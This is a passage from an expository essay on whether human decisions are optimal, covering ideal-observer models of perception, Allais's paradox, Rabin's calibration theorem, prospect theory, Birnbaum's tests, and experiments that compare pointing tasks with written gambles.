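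A group average can look ideal and hide the biases in the top row, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, over four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person gave one answer significantly more often than the other, and people tended to keep the same bias from day to day.

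But these biases may have barely reduced accuracy. With 480 trials, a split of about 55 to 45 is enough to be statistically significant. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, someone who would be right 80% of the time without bias would be right 79.6% of the time with that split. The model therefore predicts the person's accuracy almost correctly, even though it is wrong about which answers they give.

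Some of the other failures have serious consequences. Doctors looking for tumours and airport staff looking for weapons miss too many when targets are rare, even with as much time as they want. People take longer and miss fewer after a block of trials in which targets are common and they get feedback, so the misses aren't due to a limit of eyesight. Under a time limit, people spend longer on difficult trials than on easy ones, although they would earn more by spending longer on the easy ones.

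Most of this research gives people only two answers to choose from. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, showed 32 people a grid of 49 coloured dots for half a second. One colour appeared 16 times and three others 11 times each. When people could name any of the four colours, they picked the most common one 69.2% of the time. In other blocks, after a similar grid disappeared, they had to choose between the most common colour and one of the others.

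If people kept an impression of how common every colour was, they should have been right 84.2% of the time in this easier version, but they were right 78% of the time. Yeon and Rahnev's model, in which only the most prominent colour is available for the decision, came closer, predicting 79.7%. Suppose blue looks most common and the choice turns out to be between white and green. Someone who has kept only "blue" has to guess, even though her eyes took in useful information about white and green. A version with six symbols gave a similar result. People were right 71.6% of the time, while full information predicted 77.5% and the model that keeps only the most prominent symbol predicted 70.1%. This matters for ordinary perception, where a tree might belong to any of dozens of species.

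### Whether to keep the ideal observer

A defender can explain any one of these failures by changing the likelihood, the prior or the cost function. Perhaps people who take too long care about being right as well as about points. Perhaps people who repeat their last answer expect the world to stay the same, as it usually does. Rahnev and Denison object that for any likelihood, cost function and decision rule, some prior makes the rule optimal, so optimality by itself rules out very little. Judging only the decision rule doesn't help, since someone who shut her eyes and guessed would then count as optimal. They recommend that researchers test each part of the model separately instead of asking whether people are optimal.

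Research on apparent speed shows how such a test can work. Slow-moving objects look even slower when faint. One explanation is that people expect most things to be still or slow, and rely on that expectation when they can't see well. If so, fast objects should also look slower when faint. Later experiments found that they can look faster, which counts against a general expectation of slowness.

Several commentators on Rahnev and Denison wanted to keep optimality as a working hypothesis. Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, argues that optimality lets researchers make numerical predictions for a new task before collecting data, and that "suboptimal" is not a rival hypothesis because it predicts nothing in particular. When a model fails, he would add limits inside the observer, such as a restricted capacity for representing what she sees. In his example, people's estimates of a line's tilt are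 often biased away from the most common tilts, whereas a standard Bayesian model predicts a bias towards them. Stocker and a colleague showed that this bias is optimal for an observer who uses limited capacity efficiently. The same assumption led them to a new law relating the size of a bias to how finely people can tell stimuli apart.

The new law is the best part of this defence, because an extra constraint is hard to distinguish from an excuse unless it correctly predicts something besides the awkward result it was added to explain. In another commentary on Rahnev and Denison's review, Chambers and Kording add that researchers claim optimality less often than the dispute suggests. In their sample of articles on optimality in human behaviour, 30% claimed that people were optimal or nearly so, and 25% claimed that they were suboptimal.

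Wyart (2019), in *Leveraging decision consistency to decompose suboptimality in terms of its ultimate predictability*, suggests measuring how consistently people decide to separate errors that a better model could predict from errors that no model could. If someone misjudges the same picture in the same way every time she sees it, the model is missing something about her. If she gets it wrong half the time for no discernible reason, her errors may be only noise.

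### Why the fit is often good

Ideal observer models predict behavior best when people have had a lot of practice. Almost everyone has spent a lifetime looking at things while holding them, and most cue-combination experiments add many trials. Children don't combine cues optimally until they are about ten. Adults also do worse when a cue is unfamiliar, as when they judge the slope of a surface by running a single finger over it.

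Feedback often helps as well, though Ernst and Banks gave their observers none. It helps less when several strategies earn almost the same score. In the pointing example with the 500-point penalty, someone who aims 1 mm to either side of the best point still earns roughly 95% of the maximum, and she can't learn from a few dozen noisy touches that she could do better. Rahnev and Denison list this as one possible reason why people adjust too little when one stimulus is more common than the other. Because small errors in strategy lose so little, efficiency stays high and people have little reason to correct them.

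Part of the good fit comes from how researchers construct the standard. They measure each person's noise and then calculate how well someone with that much noise could do. A clumsy person who aims well for her clumsiness can reach 100% efficiency while earning far fewer points than a steady one. This tests the decision fairly but leaves out the causes of her clumsiness. The experimenter also sets the goal, so nobody has to infer how much a person values gaining 100 points relative to losing 500, provided she accepts points as her goal.

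Finally, the experimenter has already decided what there is to perceive. In his commentary on Rahnev and Denison's article, the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that this removes the hardest part of perception. An observer in the laboratory knows that there is a bar with a height and only has to estimate that height. Outside the laboratory, people have to work out what the objects are, which of their properties matter and how they are related. In Brette's example, people find it trivial to tell whether a picture contains two identical objects, but a model that estimates the values of a fixed list of variables can't do this until somebody has specified the objects.

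## Choosing between gambles with stated odds

A written gamble states its odds and payoffs, whereas a person reaching for a circle on a screen has to learn the odds from the scatter of her own reaches. With a written gamble, the model's only unknown input is the chooser's utility function, and researchers can test the independence axiom without knowing it.

### Allais's two pairs

Maurice Allais's test from 1953, in dollars instead of his francs, asks people to imagine choosing one gamble from each pair:

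| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second pair | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Allais expected many people to take the certain million in the first pair and the chance of 5 million in the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 17 of the 29 people Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested in 1974 did so.

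For someone who maximises expected utility, taking the certain million means that

$$u(1\text{M}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.89\,u(1\text{M}) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and subtracting $0.89\,u(1\text{M})$ from both sides leaves

$$0.11\,u(1\text{M}) > 0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

Taking the riskier gamble in the second pair means that $0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{M}) + 0.89\,u(0)$. Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ gives

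$$0.10\,u(5\text{M}) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{M}),$$

which contradicts the previous line. Nothing here depends on the shape of $u$, so no amount of curvature helps.

The same gambles can be run by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. In both pairs, the safer gamble pays a million on tickets 1 to 11, while the riskier one pays nothing on ticket 1 and 5 million on tickets 2 to 11. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble she takes, a million in the first pair and nothing in the second, so independence requires her to ignore them. But ticket 1 is the riskier gamble's only losing ticket in the first pair and one of 90 in the second, and many people care about that difference. Savage at first gave the common answers, then decided he had made a mistake.

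Allais also described what researchers now call the common-ratio effect. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair of gambles has the same prizes as the first, but each chance of winning is divided by four. If we set $u(0) = 0$, the first choice implies $u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000)$. Dividing by four gives $0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000)$, but the second choice implies the reverse.

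### Whether noise could explain it

People often change their minds when they see the same problem twice, so some will produce Allais's pattern by accident. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, argues that departures from a theory need not count against it if they are equally likely in each direction, but that these departures mostly go in one direction.

That argument needs some care because, as Birnbaum (2018) points out in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, people may make more errors on one problem than on the other. Suppose everyone prefers the safer gamble in both pairs, but 5% choose wrongly in the first and 30% in the second. If the errors are independent, 28.5% of people will show Allais's pattern and only 3.5% the reverse. Most people would still choose the safer gamble in each pair, though, with 95% choosing it in the first and 70% in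 the second.

Most people's choice can reverse when a payoff shared by both options changes. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers payoffs that depended on how far the Dow Jones share index moved by the next day. One option paid $25,000 for certain. The other paid $25,000 for a change below 30 points, nothing for 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 above that. The certain $25,000 was chosen by 68%. Tversky and Kahneman then replaced the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points with nothing, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. Nobody told the managers the odds, and Daniel Ellsberg showed with urns in 1961 that this can itself affect choices. But both pairs used the same events, so no fixed set of beliefs about the index makes the two majority choices consistent with expected utility theory.

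Birnbaum also describes models that estimate each problem's error rate from the choices people make when they face it twice in one session. In one such experiment, 31% of people reversed their choice on one problem and 20% on another. Allais-type violations remained after researchers allowed for such errors.

### Small bets and large ones

Allais's problems involve fortunes, but the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that expected utility also has trouble with everyday sums. Bernoulli explained caution by supposing that each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. Rabin asked how fast that added utility would have to shrink to explain why people turn down small bets.

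Take someone who refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, and would refuse it however rich she was. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Since she refuses, gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away. An average dollar of the gain is therefore worth at most 10/11 of an average dollar of the loss.
2. Each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. So a dollar at the top of the range, $110 above her present wealth, is worth at most 10/11 of a dollar at the bottom, $100 below it.
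3. The two ends are $210 apart, and the same holds at every level of wealth. The value of a dollar must fall by at least one eleventh for every $210 she gains. Once she is $10,500 richer, a dollar is worth less than 1% of what it is worth now.
4. Counting a dollar at her present wealth as 1, the utility of any gain, however large, is at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310.
5. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth for every $210 she loses. Losing $1,680, which is eight steps, costs her at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,402.

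So she must refuse a bet with an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $1 billion. Hardly anyone is that cautious, but many people would refuse the small bet.

One reply is that no plausible expected-utility maximiser would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, calculated how risk averse such a person would have to be, and found that the absurd results arise only outside the range that empirical studies support. Economists often measure risk aversion with a coefficient that equals 1 when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Someone with $100,000 and a constant coefficient would refuse Rabin's bet only if that coefficient were about 90 or higher. This is a good reason to doubt that expected-utility maximisers refuse such bets, but real people do refuse them. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues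 (2017), in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, credit a 2013 experiment by James Cox and others with showing that people make the choices Rabin assumed.

Cox and Sadiraj object instead that the axioms of expected utility do not specify what the prizes are, and that Rabin's proof works only if they are levels of total wealth. If the prizes are changes in wealth, refusing the small bet has no such consequences. Their example is a person whose utility for a change of $y$ dollars is $y^{0.9}$ when $y$ is at least 1, and $0.9y + 0.1$ below that. She refuses to risk $100 for less than about $149, so she turns down Rabin's bet, but she will risk $1,680 for $3,412.

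This preserves the axioms by dropping most economists' assumption that people care about what they end up owning. Bleichrodt and colleagues think much of the dispute is about terminology, since "utility of income" is another name for measuring outcomes from a reference point. They designed an experiment to distinguish a shift in the reference point from an equal addition to every payoff. They concluded that reference points explain why people refuse such bets, and that neither curved utility nor distorted probabilities contributes.

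Rabin's method can also be used against other theories. Cox and Sadiraj applied a similar calculation to gambles with only gains. If people are cautious enough about small gambles of this kind, any theory in which utility is a curved function of gains has absurd consequences. Adding a special dislike of losses to the theory cannot help, because these gambles have no losses. Cox and Sadiraj left open whether people are that cautious. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extended Rabin's argument to theories that drop independence.

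### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It changes expected utility in two ways. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities. In the 1992 version the value of a change $x$ is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0, \end{cases}$$

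so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function for gains is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.61.$$

The weighting function for gains turns a probability of 1% into a weight of 0.055, 10% into 0.19, 50% into 0.42 and 99% into 0.91. The last percentage point, from 99% to certainty, adds about 0.09 to the weight, much more than a percentage point in the middle of the range does. The function for losses has the same form, with a parameter of 0.69 instead of 0.61.

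In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky applied the weights to each probability separately, which can make a worse gamble look better. In an example much like one of Birnbaum's, the first gamble pays $102 or $101 with equal chance, and the second pays $98 with a 98% chance and $99 or $100 with a 1% chance each. Every outcome of the first gamble beats every outcome of the second. But with the function above, the first gamble's two weights add up to only 0.84 and the second's three weights add up to 0.98, so the second scores higher. Kahneman and Tversky dealt with this by assuming that people first discard obviously inferior gambles.

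The economist John Quiggin found a neater solution in 1982, called rank-dependent utility. List the payoffs from best to worst, $x_1, x_2, \dots$, with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, and give each payoff the weight

$$\pi_i = w(p_1 + \dots + p_i) - w(p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1}).$$

The best payoff gets the weight $w(p_1)$, and each later one gets the increase in $w$ when its probability is added to the running total. These weights always sum to 1, so the trick with the $98 gamble no longer works. More generally, a gamble always scores higher than one it dominates, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. Tversky and Kahneman adopted these weights in 1992, applying them to gains and losses separately.

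Their figures are medians from 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with a series of certain amounts over three sessions. These were the median amounts that the students treated as equal to some of the gambles:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | $14 | $78 |
| Losing $100 | −$8 | −$84 |

The average payoffs are $5 and $95 in the top row, and -$5 and -$95 in the bottom row. People typically take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. This may come partly from the difficulty of valuing gambles, rather than from attitudes to risk.

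Prospect theory also avoids Rabin's conclusion. With the 1992 medians, a person accepts an even chance of a gain or a loss only if the gain is at least about 2.7 times the loss. This person would refuse an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100, but would accept an even chance of gaining $4,700 or losing $1,680. The students were less cautious than the medians imply, and on average asked for a gain of about $202 to risk losing $100.

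### Trying the 1992 numbers on Allais

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article included a version of Allais's problem with smaller sums. Most people preferred 2,400 for certain to a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

The 1992 formulas reproduce both choices. Setting the value of 2,400 at 1 makes 2,500 worth $(2500/2400)^{0.88} = 1.037$. The weights are $w(0.33) = 0.334$, $w(0.34) = 0.339$ and $w(0.99) = 0.912$. In the first pair, the riskier gamble scores 0.334 × 1.037 + (0.912 − 0.334) = 0.924, less than the safer option's score of 1. In the second pair, the riskier gamble scores 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346, more than the safer one's 0.339. The formulas also reproduce the common-ratio effect. The 80% chance of $4,000 scores 0.78, against 1 for the certain $3,000, but when both chances are divided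 by four, the $4,000 gamble scores 0.34 and the $3,000 gamble scores 0.29.

At Allais's own stakes they fail:

| Pair | Score of safer gamble | Score of riskier gamble | Common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain, or the 2,500 gamble | 1.000 | 0.924 | Safer |
| 34% chance of 2,400, or 33% chance of 2,500 | 0.339 | 0.346 | Riskier |
| $1 million for certain, or the $5 million gamble | 1.000 | 1.493 | Safer |
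| 11% chance of $1 million, or 10% chance of $5 million | 0.195 | 0.768 | Riskier |

Let $R$ be the value of $5 million divided by the value of $1 million. A person takes the certain million only if $1 > w(0.10)R + w(0.99) - w(0.10)$, so $R$ must be below about 1.47. She takes the riskier gamble in the second pair only if $w(0.10)R > w(0.11)$, so $R$ must be above about 1.05. But the 1992 value function makes $R = 5^{0.88}$, or about 4.1, which is too high for her to take the certain million.

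A smaller exponent does not solve this. With this weighting function, Allais's first pair requires an exponent below 0.24, while the choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400 requires one above 0.38, so no single power function fits both. A value function that flattens more sharply for very large sums would fit both, and is plausible because a fifth million probably changes a life less than the first. The 1992 experiment used prizes of tens or hundreds of dollars, so its results are weak evidence about choices involving millions. Prospect theory can therefore accommodate Allais's pattern, which expected utility cannot, but it does not predict the pattern with the published parameter values.

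### A replication in 19 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They scaled the amounts, which were all hypothetical, to local incomes. When they pooled the countries, 94% of the problems replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems. The contrasts matter more because the case against expected utility rests on them. The one that failed to replicate compared preferences over gains with preferences over matching losses, for two gambles that split people evenly both times.

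Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than the 1979 originals. For example, 65% of the original participants preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000, but only 51% did in the replication. The common-ratio effect still appeared, because people were much more likely to choose the 3,000 when it was certain.

Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices that people made, but it could also account for 75% of pairs made at random. Each pair consists of two choices with two options each, and some version of prospect theory allows three of the four possible combinations. Better evidence for the theory is that 47% of the pairs fitted prospect theory but not expected utility and only 9% fitted neither, when random choice would produce 25% of each.

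### Birnbaum's critical tests

A successful replication of the 1979 problems shows that the effects are real. It does not show that prospect theory explains them correctly, because other theories predict many of the same effects. Birnbaum looked for choices that prospect theory rules out whatever its parameters, much as Allais had done for expected utility. One problem offers these two gambles:

- **K:** 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
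- **L:** 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

K dominates L because it gives a better chance of $96 and a better chance of at least $14, and is no worse at any other level. Models with rank-dependent weights therefore predict that people will choose K, for every weighting function and every increasing value function. Yet in a 1998 experiment by Birnbaum and Juan Navarrete, about 70% of undergraduates chose L, and dozens of later studies found similar results with other kinds of participants, payments and displays.

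Birnbaum had predicted this with a model called TAX, short for "transfer of attention exchange". Each line of a gamble starts with a weight that depends on its probability, typically $p^{0.7}$, and then loses part of that weight to the lines with worse payoffs. In a three-line gamble, it loses a quarter of its starting weight to each of them. The value of the gamble is the weighted average of its payoffs. Because $p^{0.7}$ gives small probabilities disproportionately large weights, splitting one line into two increases their combined weight. K has two bad lines and L has two good ones, so K's value is about $46 and L's is about $63. The parameters were rough values based on earlier data, not fitted to the new choices, which makes the correct prediction more convincing.

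In another test, with $2 million as the top prize, Birnbaum separated two changes that Allais's problem combines. The first was to show an 11% chance of a million as two lines, one of 10% and one of 1%. The second was to keep every gamble split in this way and change only the shared 89%, from nothing to a million. Under expected utility, neither change should affect choices. The 1979 version of prospect theory, without its editing rules, explains Allais's pattern by the way the lines are split, and the 1992 version explains it by the change in the shared part. In the experiments both changes affected choices, but changing the shared part moved them in the opposite direction from the one that would explain Allais's pattern under the 1992 version.

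Birnbaum concludes that both versions of prospect theory are false as descriptions and that TAX is the best account so far. TAX is his own model, but the choices of L over K are a serious problem for prospect theory whether or not TAX is right.

### What most theories keep

By 2000, Starmer had counted well over ten rivals to expected utility, most of which drop independence but keep transitivity and dominance. The choices of L over K are evidence against any theory in which people never choose a dominated gamble. But choosing L loses only 40 cents on average ($87.30 against $87.70 for K), and the better gamble is hard to spot.

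Theories that abandon transitivity have not done better. According to one of them, the priority heuristic, people compare the worst payoffs first, then the chances of getting them, then the best payoffs, and stop at the first difference that is large enough. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez, it predicted only 30% of majority choices between pairs of gambles, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Birnbaum finds that circular preferences are rare after accounting for errors, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' analysis of response times suggests that they are more common among gambles like Tversky's.

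People also do something close to multiplying each prize by its probability when the gambles differ clearly. Most people choose a 90% chance of $100 and otherwise $5 over a 90% chance of $50 and otherwise $20. The first gamble pays $90.50 on average and the second pays $47. When the chance of the larger prize falls to 10% in both gambles, most people switch to the second, which now pays $23 on average against $14.50 for the first. Someone who compared only the prizes, or only the worst outcomes, would have no reason to switch.

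## The same decision as numbers and as movement

People earn close to the maximum when they decide where to point, yet many people break the independence axiom when they choose between written gambles. The experiments differ in much more than whether the decision involves a movement. People in a pointing experiment make hundreds of decisions, see how each one turns out, and learn the odds from their own misses. People who choose between written gambles usually decide once, from printed odds, and never find out what they would have won. These differences are a reason not to take the results at face value. Taken that way, the results would mean that our ancestors were better at choosing where to put their feet on a rocky ridge than at choosing which prey to hunt, as Jarvstad (2012) observes in the doctoral thesis *The optimality of perception and cognition*.

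### Turning a gamble into a target

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, removed some of these differences by giving the same people the same gambles in both forms. To turn a gamble into a movement, a researcher has someone practise hitting a target quickly and measures how widely her touches scatter. The target can be a strip so tall that only sideways errors matter. If those errors follow the normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and she aims at the middle, she hits a strip of width $w$ with probability

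$$p = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For someone with a scatter of 4 mm, a strip 1 mm wide gives a 10% chance, 5.4 mm gives 50% and 15.7 mm gives 95%. "A 10% chance of $50" then becomes "$50 if you hit this 1 mm strip". She looks at two such targets and picks the one she would rather try for.

The first experiment used gambles like Allais's, and people took more risks when the gambles were presented as targets than as numbers. They broke the independence axiom to a similar extent in both forms, according to Jarvstad's summary.

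The second experiment estimated how each person valued money and weighted probabilities. Wu and colleagues' supplement lists 120 pairs of gambles, many of them arranged in ladders like this one:

| Rung | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 96% chance of $30 | 80% chance of $36 |
| Third | 72% chance of $30 | 60% chance of $36 |
| Second | 48% chance of $30 | 40% chance of $36 |
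| Bottom | 24% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $36 |

The two gambles on each rung have the same average payout. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount, but overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones, will take the safer gamble at the top and the riskier one at the bottom, a pattern called the common-ratio effect. Someone with the opposite weighting will do the reverse.

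Wu and colleagues found that people choosing between written gambles showed the usual distortion, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The same people showed the opposite distortion when winning depended on hitting a target. How they valued the money did not differ consistently between the two tasks. "Small" is relative here, since no chance of winning in this experiment was below 20%.

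The result depends on the assumption that people know their own hit rates. Wu and colleagues calculated each rate from the person's actual scatter, which the person may misjudge. If someone underestimates how often she will hit a narrow strip, she will avoid it, and she will appear in the fitted model to underweight small probabilities.

Later work suggests that the reversal Wu and colleagues found is not a general feature of decisions about movement. In *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, O'Brien and Ahmed (2015) had 20 young adults choose between targets that they reached for with an arm or leaned towards with the whole body. At ground level, people took more risks when leaning than when reaching. O'Brien and Ahmed found no consistent distortion of probability or value behind this difference, and suggest that people misjudged how variable their own movements were.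 When people stood at the edge of a platform 80 cm high, they overweighted small probabilities more when leaning, perhaps because a fall now seemed worth guarding against.

### Adding a task with no movement

Jarvstad's thesis describes an experiment, published in 2013 with Ulrike Hahn, Simon Rushton and Paul Warren, that added mental arithmetic. Eighteen people practised pointing at a bar and adding four numbers, both against the clock. A sum counted as a hit if it came within a set margin of the true answer, such as 6 either way. A wider bar or margin was easier to hit. A 50% chance could therefore appear as a printed number, a bar, or a margin for a sum, with the bar and margin fitted to each person's own record.

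Everyone then chose one gamble from each of the same 120 pairs in all three forms. They got no feedback, so they could not learn which choices paid, but they knew that one of their choices would be played for money at the end.

In each form of the decision, people chose the gamble with the higher average payout about 75% of the time, and their choices were worth about 92% of the maximum. Their mistakes lost them little money because most came when the two gambles were worth nearly the same. Statistical tests favoured equal earnings across the forms over unequal earnings by factors of 3.6 to 5.6, which is moderate evidence.

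The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Choosing at random would earn roughly three-quarters of the maximum if one gamble in each pair has the better chance, the other has the bigger prize, and the numbers are spread evenly over ranges like Jarvstad's. People closed about two-thirds of the gap between random and perfect choices. But they did equally well with numbers, sums and bars.

Jarvstad also fitted prospect theory to the choices. When he assumed that people knew their true hit rates, the average person underweighted small probabilities with bars and overweighted them in print, much as Wu and colleagues had found. But the average person also underweighted them with sums, which involve no aiming, so the reversal can't be due to something special about movement.

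The likely cause is mistaken belief. During practice, people had regularly set the width of target that they thought they would hit 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the time. Most set it too wide, so they hit more often than they expected. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of hitting a target, believes it is 5%, and gives it a weight of 7%. She underweights the true chance but overweights the chance she thinks she has. When Jarvstad replaced the true hit rates with people's own estimates, most of them overweighted small probabilities in all three forms. A simple model with no probability weighting also generally fitted the choices better with these estimates than with the true rates, so the estimates were not just careless answers.

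Choices depended more on who was choosing than on the form of the gamble. A person's choices in one form were easier to predict from her own choices in the other forms than from other people's choices in the same form.

In another comparison in the thesis, five people decided how long to spend on each problem. They had two minutes to earn as many points as they could, gaining one for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. They did this in three tasks: judging the direction of moving dots, adding numbers and mentally rotating shapes. They timed themselves about equally well in all three, and someone who rushed in one task tended to rush in the others.

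### Learning the odds by sampling

Few everyday risks come with printed odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the examples of backing up a hard drive and crossing a busy street. To study such decisions they let people press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each paid, and then choose one to play for real money. One of their problems was:

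- a 10% chance of 32, otherwise nothing;
- 3 for certain.

The gamble is worth 3.2 on average. According to Jarvstad's thesis, about 50% of people took the certain 3 when they read the odds, but about 80% did after sampling. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. People who read about a rare event tend to act as if it were more likely than it is, while those who learn about it by sampling often act as if it were less likely.

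Sampling error explains some of this gap. Someone who presses the first button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32. If she then takes the certain 3, she may still be weighting what she saw correctly. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In 20 presses she should see the 32 twice on average, but she has a 39% chance of seeing it less than twice and only a 32% chance of seeing it more than twice. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error accounts for the gap.

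Subjective expected utility can accommodate sampling error, which affects only what a person believes, but not underweighting, which means she gives an event less weight than her own belief warrants. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare her choice with the payoffs she saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, a 2024 review, mentions another possibility, that people give more weight to what they saw last. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws even if it came up as often as expected.

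The pattern also appears when people choose repeatedly and are paid each time. In an experiment Greg Barron and Ido Erev published in 2003, people chose the 10% chance of 32 over the certain 3 only 28% of the time. When the amounts were losses, they chose a 10% chance of losing 32 over a certain loss of 3 in 60% of choices. People usually show the opposite preferences when the odds are printed.

Jarvstad doubts that sampling buttons and reading odds are comparable at all. Someone pressing buttons can track each button's average payoff and choose the higher one without estimating a probability. His own participants could not do this, because they had practised hitting targets but had never been paid for any of the gambles. That may be one reason the gap disappeared in his experiment once he allowed for their beliefs.

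Outside the laboratory, people often have both a description of a risk and their own experience of it, like a driver who sees a warning sign on a road she uses every day. In *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018) found that adding written odds made little difference in simple tasks, where people soon learned which choices paid. The odds helped more in harder tasks, such as choosing among four decks of cards with complicated payoffs, but this benefit shrank when the task was so complicated that the description was hard to understand.

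### Lost earnings and broken axioms

The two fields also define a bad decision differently. Researchers who study pointing compare a person's earnings with those of an ideal observer, while researchers who use written gambles check whether choices violate axioms. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, give an example from Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's problem. Most people choose a certain 2,400 over a gamble worth 2,409 on average, which loses them only 0.4%. By the standard used in pointing research, that choice is close to ideal.

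A person can also do badly on earnings without breaking any axiom. Someone who needs 3 pounds for a bus fare, and has no use for more money, will take a 95% chance of 3 pounds over a 90% chance of 54 pounds. Her choice is consistent with expected utility, but she gives up more than 45 pounds on average.

Most of the contrast between the two kinds of task disappears when researchers judge both by the same standard. Wu and colleagues' participants violated the independence axiom with targets as well as with printed odds, and Jarvstad's participants earned about the same share of the maximum possible with both.

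Even in pointing tasks, whether a person counts as "optimal" can depend on details that would make no difference to an ideal observer. Jarvstad and colleagues ran two experiments with eight people in each. On every trial, people had 550 milliseconds to hit either a small target worth 100 points or a larger one worth 50 points in the first experiment and 75 in the second. They lost 25 points for a miss. The second experiment also had bigger targets, different distances and more trials. Six of the eight people in the first experiment were statistically indistinguishable from optimal, but only one of the eight in the second was, even though people earned similar shares of the maximum in both.

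The explanation lies in the ideal observer's luck. Its earnings vary from one run of the experiment to the next, and researchers call a person suboptimal only if she earns less than nearly all of the ideal observer's runs. The more its earnings vary, the easier it is for her to pass. Jarvstad and colleagues give an example with two targets, each attempted 40 times, where a miss costs 5 points:

| | Reward for target hit 50% of the time | Reward for target hit 80% of the time | Ideal average for the two together | Width of 95% range |
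|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 259 | 10 | 134 | about 80 |
| Version B | 115 | 100 | 134 | about 45 |

Someone who averages 105 points counts as optimal in version A, where the optimal range starts at about 94, but not in version B, where it starts at about 112. In simulations, changing the rewards and target sizes together accounted for most of the difference between the two real experiments.

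Jarvstad and colleagues also found errors that the usual comparison with an ideal observer misses. People moved faster than they needed to when a target was near, and aimed less precisely at large targets than at small ones, even though they still missed some of the large ones. The ideal observer is given each person's own scatter, including this avoidable imprecision. In a follow-up, five people were asked to be equally precise with both sizes, and three clearly were. Comparing the original participants with ideal observers that were equally precise with both sizes lowered their efficiency by only about two percentage points.

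### Errors people do not allow for

In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) think that the difference is real but depends on where the noise comes from. Perception researchers usually make a task hard by making things difficult to see. In tasks with words or numbers, everything is easy to see, and the difficulty lies in combining the information. Herce Castañón and colleagues propose that people allow for the noise in what they see but overlook the noise that arises when they combine information.

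They tested this within a single task. People saw a ring of eight striped patches and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from horizontal. Faint patches were harder to see, while widely varying tilts left each patch clear but made the average harder to work out. The researchers chose levels of faintness and variety that each lowered accuracy by the same amount, about 12 percentage points.

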